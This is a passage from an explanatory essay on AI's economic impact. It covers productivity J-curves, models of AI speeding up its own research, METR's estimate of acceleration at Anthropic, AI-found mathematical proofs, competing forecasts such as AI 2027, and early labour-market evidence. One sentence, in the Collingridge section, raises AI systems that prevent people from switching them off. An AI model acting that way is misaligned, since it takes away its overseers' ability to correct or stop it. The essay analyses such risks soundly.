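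An average near zero may also hide firms that are doing well. Furman divides companies into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they pay many people to work out how to use AI. Most have not seriously started. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a great deal. Brynjolfsson describes a small group of firms that let AI agents carry out whole processes and finish in hours what used to take weeks. There were similar reports from the first factories to reorganise around electric motors. These accounts of AI are anecdotes from two optimists, and nobody has yet measured the leading firms' gains across a whole industry.

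### What the figures should show by 2028

Weak total factor productivity in 2026 is consistent both with a J-curve and with a technology that will never do much for the economy. By 2028 the evidence should differ more:

| Evidence | On a J-curve, payoff begun | On a J-curve, still investing | No large payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | Grows by nearly 3% a year, as in 1995–2004, even if data-centre building slows | Grows by about 2% a year, largely through investment | Falls back towards 1.5% a year once building slows |
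| Total factor productivity | Grows by well over 1% a year | Hardly grows | Hardly grows |
| Industries | Gains spread from software to fields such as insurance, retail and health care | Gains stay mostly in software | Heavy users of AI do no better than others |
| Firms that reorganised first | Large gains, which competitors copy | Large gains, but few firms have followed | Small gains, and some firms go back to old methods |
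| Staff time spent on redesign and training | Levels off while output keeps rising | Still grows | Falls without a rise in output |

The growth rates are rough guides taken from the computer boom and the slower years after it. A payoff could be smaller than the computer's and still be real. Baily and colleagues note that earlier computing, including older forms of AI, already contributes to the normal growth rate. If those contributions are fading, generative AI would have to replace them before growth could rise.

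National statistics alone cannot show whether a country is still investing in AI or wasting its money. Syverson and his co-authors found that official figures can understate the productivity gains from a new technology for well over a decade, so poor figures in 2028 would not prove that AI had failed. Results from the firms that reorganised first would be better evidence, as they were for the electric motor. If companies that rebuilt their work around AI in 2025 and 2026 had gained little by 2028, much of the money spent on data centres would probably have been lost.

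A real economic gain might also be hard to recognise by then. When the San Francisco Fed's economists reran their model with data only up to 1997, the estimated probability of a high-growth period was rising but still short of certainty, although the computer boom was already under way.

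## Would AI that can invent break the historical pattern?

People had to design the single-storey factories that made the best use of electric motors, and the gains from steam and computers depended on people in the same way. Advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, including research, could devise such complementary innovations itself. For example, it could work out how a hospital should reorganise to use it. It could also help build better AI, which would then do both kinds of work faster, creating a feedback loop. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months.

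The history of the electric motor suggests roughly how much time such an AI could have saved. After reliable motors went on sale in 1885, people took at most sixteen years to work out how to reorganise a factory around them, but factory productivity surged only after 1919. An AI that had designed the ideal electric factory in 1885 would have saved up to sixteen years, and perhaps a few more by redesigning lathes and generators. But owners would still have had mills they had already paid for, and utilities would still have needed to build power stations.

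### An equation for ideas

Growth economists treat ideas as something that researchers produce, and the economist Charles Jones showed in the 1990s how to allow for ideas becoming harder to find. In its simplest form, his equation is

growth of A = c × R / A^β.

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at the same rate for ever. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors, estimates that β is about 3 for the American economy. Steady growth then needs research effort to grow three times as fast as technology. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3% a year.

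In this steady state, each year of normal progress takes 4% more research than the year before. If the first year takes 1 unit of research, the first ten years take 12 units and the first hundred take 1,238. Fitting a century of progress into ten years would therefore need 1,238/12, or about 103 times the normal amount of research. Smaller increases have these effects:

| Research effort over ten years (normal = 1) | Progress made, in years at the normal rate |
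|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 157 |

Ten times the research brings less than ten times the progress, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. If AI multiplied research effort only once and effort then returned to growing by 4% a year, technology would eventually return to growing by 1.3% a year, though from a higher level.

The feedback argument adds that better technology can itself raise research effort. The clearest case is AI software running on a fixed number of chips, with no people involved. Let A now stand for the efficiency of the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in step with A and the equation becomes

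growth of A = c × A / A^β = c × A^(1−β).

Everything now depends on whether β is above or below 1. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |

If β is 0.5, each improvement more than offsets the extra difficulty of the next, so progress speeds up even with a fixed number of chips. Taken literally, the equation then implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That is impossible, so chips, data or something else would have to run short first. If β is 1.5, the same feedback exists but is too weak to offset the growing difficulty, and progress slows down. Researchers have not settled whether β is above or below 1 for AI software.

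### When one slow step sets the pace

The last calculation assumed that AI does all of the research. If people or laboratories still have to do an essential part, that part limits the whole. Suppose AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
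|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

When AI is very fast, automating the last 1% of the work matters more than automating the other 99%. The same reasoning applies to programmers, according to a discussion of a note by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR. If half their time goes on other work they cannot skip, even instant coding can at most double their output.

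The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a 1.6x speed-up in engineering at AI companies, but only about a 1.15x speed-up in overall AI progress. Amdahl's law gives the same overall speed-up if engineering is about 35% of the work, since 1/(0.65 + 0.35/1.6) ≈ 1.15.

The formula is too pessimistic where researchers can replace a slow step with a faster one, such as a simulation, or run many slow steps at once. If testing a medicine takes seven years, testing a hundred at once gives results for all of them in seven years. Slow steps limit the pace much more when each discovery depends on the last. Five medicines, each designed from the trial results of the one before, would take 35 years to test, however quickly AI designed them.

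### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

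Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

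METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other factors 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The published evidence indicates that AI is making researchers faster without replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw early signs that this might change.

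A single doubling of the pace does not show that the feedback can sustain itself, because people who use a good new tool can double their pace once and stay there. If the feedback were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising even if the company stopped adding staff and chips. METR takes the possibility seriously. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

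Other measurements fit an accelerating trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models and doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, which is also the main limitation of METR's work at Anthropic.

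### What the new proofs show about overlooked ideas

Potter's list of inventions could not include ideas that nobody has had yet, but mathematicians do keep lists of unsolved problems. When an AI works through such a list, the results show how many of the problems could already have been solved.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's Claude models to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*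 (Pagel, 2026), the proof consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of computing on OpenAI's ordinary service, and they estimate very roughly that this would cost $100 to $1,000. The cost of the final search was therefore not what had delayed most of these answers.

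However, OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved only about 6% of them. In *Open No More*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) added that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), published two months later after further AI breakthroughs, he still advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

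Many people have looked at a famous open problem for decades, but they may still have overlooked a way to solve it. Solutions to such problems differ greatly in how long the necessary tools had been available.

In some cases the full answer already existed. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used to browse a website of problems left by Paul Erdős. Some looked too easy to be open, and after enough searching he would find a published solution. A program that can search the literature well will find such solutions quickly without inventing anything.

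Other solutions put known tools to new uses. The mathematician Roman Sauer likes to replace a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He had used this trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended the work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Anyone who had read those papers could have tried the same thing, but few people know the fields of both problems.

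One of October's most admired results was also largely a combination of existing methods. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, which excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip where they could lie. Leech and his co-authors note that the paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

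In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points that had been open since 1946. A week later, people adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. As with the phonograph, such quick copying suggests that people had lacked the idea more than the skill to use it.

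The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is different. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, computers cannot efficiently find even slightly better answers than the standard methods do. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She says the proof uses a recursive construction to create "a completely new bizarre code". It uses neither of the two codes that specialists had relied on. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists, so others might have proved the conjecture another way.

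Before these results, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". The Unique Games proof is hard to reconcile with that judgement. The models also did not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which takes only one lucky find. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

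Some proofs also depended on very recent work. OpenAI's model showed that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody could have reached the answer in 1990, at least by this route, and the proof came almost as soon as the route became possible.

Even simultaneous invention has reappeared with AI. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The conjecture, from the late 1970s, compares two formulas for combining the numbers in a square grid. The determinant and the permanent have the same terms, but the determinant subtracts some of them while the permanent adds them all. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the determinant takes a manageable number of additions and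 multiplications, whereas Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n × n grid takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The difference suggests that the companies found their proofs separately. As with Edison and Cros, some obstacle had probably just disappeared, and here the most likely change is that the models had become good enough.

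Nobody seems to have measured how long these proofs had been possible before they were found. This could be done by identifying the most recent published result that each proof depends on. If most of the October proofs need nothing published after 1990, mathematicians had been overlooking a great deal, and researchers in other sciences may be doing the same. If most need work from the past few years, AI has mainly been quick to use new tools. A list of open problems also leaves out questions that nobody has thought to ask, which may include the largest oversights.

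### Why a medicine is harder to check than a proof

A computer can check a proof written in Lean without anyone's opinion or consent. A program that writes such proofs is still useful if 99 in 100 are wrong, because the checker rejects the failures. People only have to make sure that the computer has proved the right statement, which is nine lines long for the result about the zeros.

Medicines invented by AI would still have to be tested in patients. Suppose hospitals can test 20 new medicines a year and 10% of them work, which gives two useful ones. An AI that increases the number of promising molecules from 100 to 100,000 doesn't change this, because hospitals still test only 20. If the AI also chooses better, so that 30% of those tested work, the number of useful medicines rises to six, which is an excellent result but far smaller than the thousandfold increase in promising molecules.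 Testing can also be slow, since a medicine meant to prevent strokes over ten years may have to be taken for ten years before anyone knows whether it works.

New institutions are harder still. An AI could draft a plan for reorganising a country's schools in minutes, but the plan's effects would not appear until the children had grown up. Teachers and parents would change their behaviour in response to the plan. People would also disagree about whether the result was an improvement, whereas mathematicians nearly always agree on what counts as a proof.

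AI research lies between mathematics and medicine in how easily results can be checked. Researchers can test a new training method on a small model within days, but a high score does not guarantee that the model will be useful. The speed of these tests helps to explain why the feedback argument looks strongest for AI itself.

Even a correct proof may have no immediate use. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, by reducing the log n factor in its running time to (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that would save about one step in three trillion, even if the new method added no steps elsewhere. Aaronson expects practical benefits once mathematicians understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere.

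*Initial Thoughts on RH*, a 2026 post by the mathematician who writes the blog Persiflage, observes that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, but can now exist without that understanding. It concludes that work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin. If only people can turn proofs into applications, progress will be limited by how fast they can read. If AI can do that too, the next limit will be how fast the applications can be tested in the world.

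### Normal technology or a century in a decade?

Two essays from 2025 give the fullest arguments for opposite expectations about AI's effects on society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is important but will take decades to change society, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods, which can be fast, from the development of useful products and from diffusion, which depends on how quickly people and organisations can change.

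"AI as Normal Technology" gives safety as one of its main reasons for expecting AI to spread slowly. One of its examples is a program that Epic sold to American hospitals to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers studied it in use. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt new systems slowly.

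Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that tests overstate how useful AI is. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not answering exam questions. Some knowledge comes only from use. Companies developing self-driving cars had to learn from driving on real roads, and could not expand their fleets until the cars were safe enough.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Human research effort grows by under 5% a year. They calculate that AI's research effort is growing roughly 25-fold a year, more than 500 times as fast, through more chips, better models and more efficient ways of running them. If that growth continued after AI matched the whole human research effort, total effort would increase a hundredfold within eighteen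 months, which is the increase the idea equation requires for a century of progress in a decade.

This argument is powerful if research effort is what limits progress. By the slow-step formula, going ten times as fast also requires that the steps AI cannot shorten take up less than a tenth of the time that progress normally takes. That looks achievable in mathematics and software, but very doubtful for medicines, power stations and anything else that needs years of trials or construction, unless people can run most of the slow steps at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments take time, but expect abundant AI research to get much more out of each one. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of the missing knowledge can come only from cautious use in the real world. This is the most important disagreement, and neither the October proofs nor METR's figures can settle it, because both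 come from fields where answers arrive quickly.

The two sides are also predicting partly different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus mainly on what people and AI will be able to make, and Narayanan and Kapoor on what society will use. Both predictions could come true, since laboratories might produce a century's worth of designs in ten years while hospitals, builders and governments adopt them at the usual speed. The recent evidence is compatible with this. AI has been solving famous problems at an unprecedented rate, while nearly nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported no change in sales per employee.

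They also disagree about how far people will let AI act without them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and regulators to keep people in charge of important decisions, partly because mistakes are expensive. If so, the need for human attention will still slow work down, because people chose to keep it. A company may find it hard to stick to that choice if its rivals hand over more decisions and suffer no obvious harm, but a serious accident could strengthen its commitment.

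In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the limits of their view in a joint article with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do essentially everything people can do. They also agreed that AI with that ability would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use within a few years. So the dispute is less about what such a system would do than about how soon anyone will build one, and how much of the world's work it could do without waiting for people.

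## How can a society prepare for effects that nobody can yet picture?

Whether advanced AI takes years or decades to change society, people will have to make decisions about it before they can see its effects. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his warning that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

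Studying a new technology more closely helps only a little, because its indirect effects have yet to appear. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that a technology is still changing in its early stages, so its effects become clear only after people have built it into products and routines. By the time Americans could see what mass car ownership did to their cities, millions had bought houses they could reach only by car.

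### Choices that are cheap to correct

Collingridge advised assuming that some decisions will be mistakes, and preferring decisions that are quick and cheap to correct. He called the cost of applying a remedy the "control cost". When nobody knows that cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they have to abandon it. He also recommended keeping several technologies in use and favouring those in which mistakes show up early and do little damage. His examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power and the American space shuttle, which had long lead times and needed a lot of capital.

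Flexibility has a price, because small or temporary systems lose economies of scale. Suppose a hospital group can install one large AI system for all its administration, or several smaller ones while keeping its old arrangements running:

| Choice | Result if it works well | Result if it is a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One large system | Gain of $100 million | Loss of $80 million |
| Smaller systems, old arrangements kept | Gain of $80 million | Loss of $10 million |

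The flexible choice gives up $20 million if all goes well and saves $70 million if there is a serious mistake. If p is the chance of a serious mistake, flexibility is better on average when 70p > 20(1 − p), or when p is above about 22%. The managers can estimate p from how often similar projects have failed, without knowing what would go wrong with this one.

AI software often does well by Collingridge's standard, since a hospital can stop using a program, but data centres do much worse. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies plan to raise their capital spending by $500 billion over 2026 levels. Macroeconomists polled at the end of November expected the American economy to keep growing, but thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession. A government that wanted to slow AI down might therefore have to risk a recession.

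Collingridge described how electricity planners built extra power stations in case demand rose. Customers got used to plentiful power, and the resulting rise in demand seemed to prove the planners right. Companies that build data centres to meet the demand they expect will also have a strong reason to find uses for them.

Critics mainly object that Collingridge separated technology from society, as if engineers made a machine and the public then tried to steer it. Customers, officials and engineers shape a technology together throughout its life, so it may never have a distinct early stage when it is easy to change. Collingridge replied that the story of technology obviously includes its social side.

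Genus and Stirling identify a gap in Collingridge's proposal that seems more serious. He wanted interest groups to share power over a technology, each with a veto, but he did not explain how to decide in advance whom the technology would affect. For example, a committee on the phonograph in 1878 could not have included the cinema pianists who later lost work to recorded sound, because cinema did not yet exist.

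His remedy also works only if people can correct mistakes faster than they come to depend on the technology. The length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling every few months, whereas a careful study of its effect on jobs can take years. Some mistakes might be impossible to correct, such as giving control to AI systems that then prevent people from switching them off.

### A detailed scenario: *AI 2027*

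In April 2025, a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the following three years. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading AI company early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. Writing such a story forces people to make their assumptions fit together, and it gives readers specific claims to check.

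*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the AI Futures Project's own predictions for 2025. The quantities the group could measure had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would stretch to 21/0.65 = 32 months, so the events predicted for January 2027 would happen around the end of 2027. The group judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace, including one that AI personal assistants would struggle to get widespread use. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most.

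The 65% depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 measured predictions concerned computing power, so *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) averaged by category to stop these from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. By coincidence, a later version of the paper also raised the estimate to about 75% after more data arrived in July.

Meanwhile, the group's own forecasts moved back and forth. The group became more cautious during 2025. At the start of 2026 its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought there was an even chance that by late 2029 an AI company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates were only slightly earlier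 and that they felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later they changed their minds sharply. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

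Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. They had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

Such a surprise is a reason both to take the acceleration seriously and to doubt the models. The forecasters could not say with confidence why their model had failed. After they restricted it to cases that matched the new estimate, its median date for the AI researcher was February 2027, while simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on data about Anthropic, so they are not independent. METR's own estimate was also very uncertain.

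Other detailed AI forecasts also have a reasonable record. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that a reader who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", though the blog's author, Scott Alexander, was not a neutral judge, having helped to write *AI 2027*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as still open, two as too early to judge, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

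These scores mostly concern what AI can do and how much money its makers earn, so they are little help in judging whether scenarios can predict changes in families or towns. But a scenario can be useful even if its dates are wrong. A government that considers the events of *AI 2027* merely possible can still ask whether its plans would survive them. The scenario's authors want companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI while countries negotiate an agreement. This would keep options open, but it would also delay whatever benefits the AI would bring. Collingridge also noted that competition makes it harder to change direction, because rivals concentrate on winning the race they are already in.

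### What panels of experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough survey on growth and jobs. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it covered economists, AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 but expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts.

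The survey also described a scenario of rapid progress in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the 69 economists gave this a 14% chance on average. If it happened, they expected the economy to grow by 3.5% a year and the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

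Most of the disagreement about these long-run outcomes was about what very capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of AI itself would leave much of the argument unsettled. Published estimates of the economic effects also differ widely. Karger and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and a theoretical model in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse.

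Nobody can score the forecasts for 2030 yet, but some shorter-term forecasts have results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the forecasts of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel predicted that year about the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time.

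| Subject | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem in 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |
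| Longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The forecasters were fairly good at predicting test scores and worse at predicting revenue and public opinion. They started from an outdated revenue figure, but that explains only part of their error. The more optimistic forecasters assumed threefold growth, which would have given $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold.

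The last row shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, a new model had nearly reached the experts' forecast for the whole year. The same experts thought it would probably be about 2050 before a majority of the panel agreed that human-level AI existed. They gave that answer before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report.

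The panel had also given about a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. These seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, include the Riemann hypothesis, which AI has since proved. But *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, from the same institute, explains that a solution counts only after the prize-giver accepts it, at least two years after publication. Some panellists may have expected a proof but doubted that it would be accepted in time. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, had read the rules closely and gave a 2% chance for 2027 and 40% for 2030.

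So far, experts' cautious forecasts about jobs look more accurate than the warnings from industry. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the median expert's forecast of 2% growth in white-collar employment by 2030 with some industry leaders' forecasts of 10–20% unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs considers the layoffs delayed and expects another year of little hiring and few dismissals. Employers are more optimistic, and the more than 1,500 large employers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) expect 89 million more jobs by 2032, though the report warns that one worker in seven risks being left behind.

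### Measuring effects as they begin

Researchers can also look for effects while they are still small. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics did not publish its count of theatre musicians until 1931, when more than half of American cinemas already had sound equipment. Economists began looking for AI's effects on jobs within about three years of ChatGPT's release, but disagree about what they have found.

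In the best-known finding, Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors reported in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. A later study found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI but not in others, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). However, researchers found that a similar decline among young workers in Denmark was no greater in firms that encouraged the use of AI. Another study attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

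The timing also raises doubts about AI's role. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study in which job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when interest rates were rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where Brynjolfsson works, acknowledged in August that the gap between more and less exposed young workers shrinks after accounting for education, and that some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

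The Danish study is the most useful model because it checks whether the firms that encouraged AI were the ones that changed. National totals can rule out a sudden collapse in employment, but they can't separate a 1% effect from the other reasons people gain and lose jobs.

Brookings also points out that these studies cover occupations that already exist. A statistician in 1880 could have counted every musician in America without finding anyone who edited recordings. Tracking can give early warning about jobs people already know to watch, but is much less likely to reveal new kinds of work.

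### Reasoning from a removed constraint

A list of what people have always had to put up with can suggest effects that a description of the machine does not. The method has four steps:

1. State in one sentence a constraint that the technology removes.
2. List the people who earned a living from the constraint, built habits around it or suffered from it.
3. Ask what each of them would do if it disappeared.
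4. Ask what else would still hold them back.

For the phonograph, the constraint was that nobody could hear music unless a player was present. Someone applying the method in 1878 might have produced this list:

| Who depended on the player's presence? | What might they do without it? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre owners, who had to hire an orchestra | Dismiss the players once a machine was loud enough | The number of American theatre musicians halved between 1929 and 1931 |
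| Families who learned an instrument to have music at home | Play less | Playing ceased to be the usual way to have music at home |
| Singers with no rival in their own town | Lose listeners to better singers elsewhere | Television later did this to local entertainers |
| Pupils with no good teacher nearby | Learn by listening | Bix Beiderbecke taught himself jazz from records |
| Audiences who had to gather at a fixed time | Listen alone, whenever they liked | Private listening became common |

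Unlike Edison's own list, this one shows who might lose work. The fourth step would also have shown that the theatre orchestra was safe until someone made the machine much louder, but not that doing so would take fifty years.

The method would have missed the cinema pianist, because cinemas did not yet exist. It could not have described the music that Beiderbecke's generation later made. It would also have missed the three-minute song, which came from a new constraint, the short playing time of a disc. And it would have raised false alarms about preachers, professors and actors, who kept their audiences even though sermons, lectures and plays also required somebody to be present. Anyone can fill in such a table afterwards, so the method is a way to find possibilities. Other evidence has to show which are likely.

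AI removes the need for a trained person to spend hours on a competent draft of a report, contract or computer program. Employers met that need partly by hiring juniors, who learned the trade by writing the drafts. Stanford's review of the evidence describes firms dropping tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs. If that continues, a profession could run short of experienced people ten or fifteen years later, even though each firm's saving was sensible.

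People whose whole job is to produce routine text are more directly exposed to AI. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that economists in the Karger survey expected employment to fall most among groups such as clerks and customer service staff. Expert teams could also be smaller. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work.

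Other institutions rely on writing taking effort, though they never planned to. A planning office can read every objection carefully because most people won't spend an evening writing one. Reading 1,000 letters a year at half an hour each takes 500 hours of staff time. If AI makes the letters effortless to write and 10,000 arrive, reading them takes 5,000 hours, or about three full-time employees. The office might use AI to read them, charge a fee or stop accepting letters, and each choice would change who gets heard. Teachers and employers face a related problem, because they have treated a good essay or application as evidence that its writer understood the subject or cared about the job.

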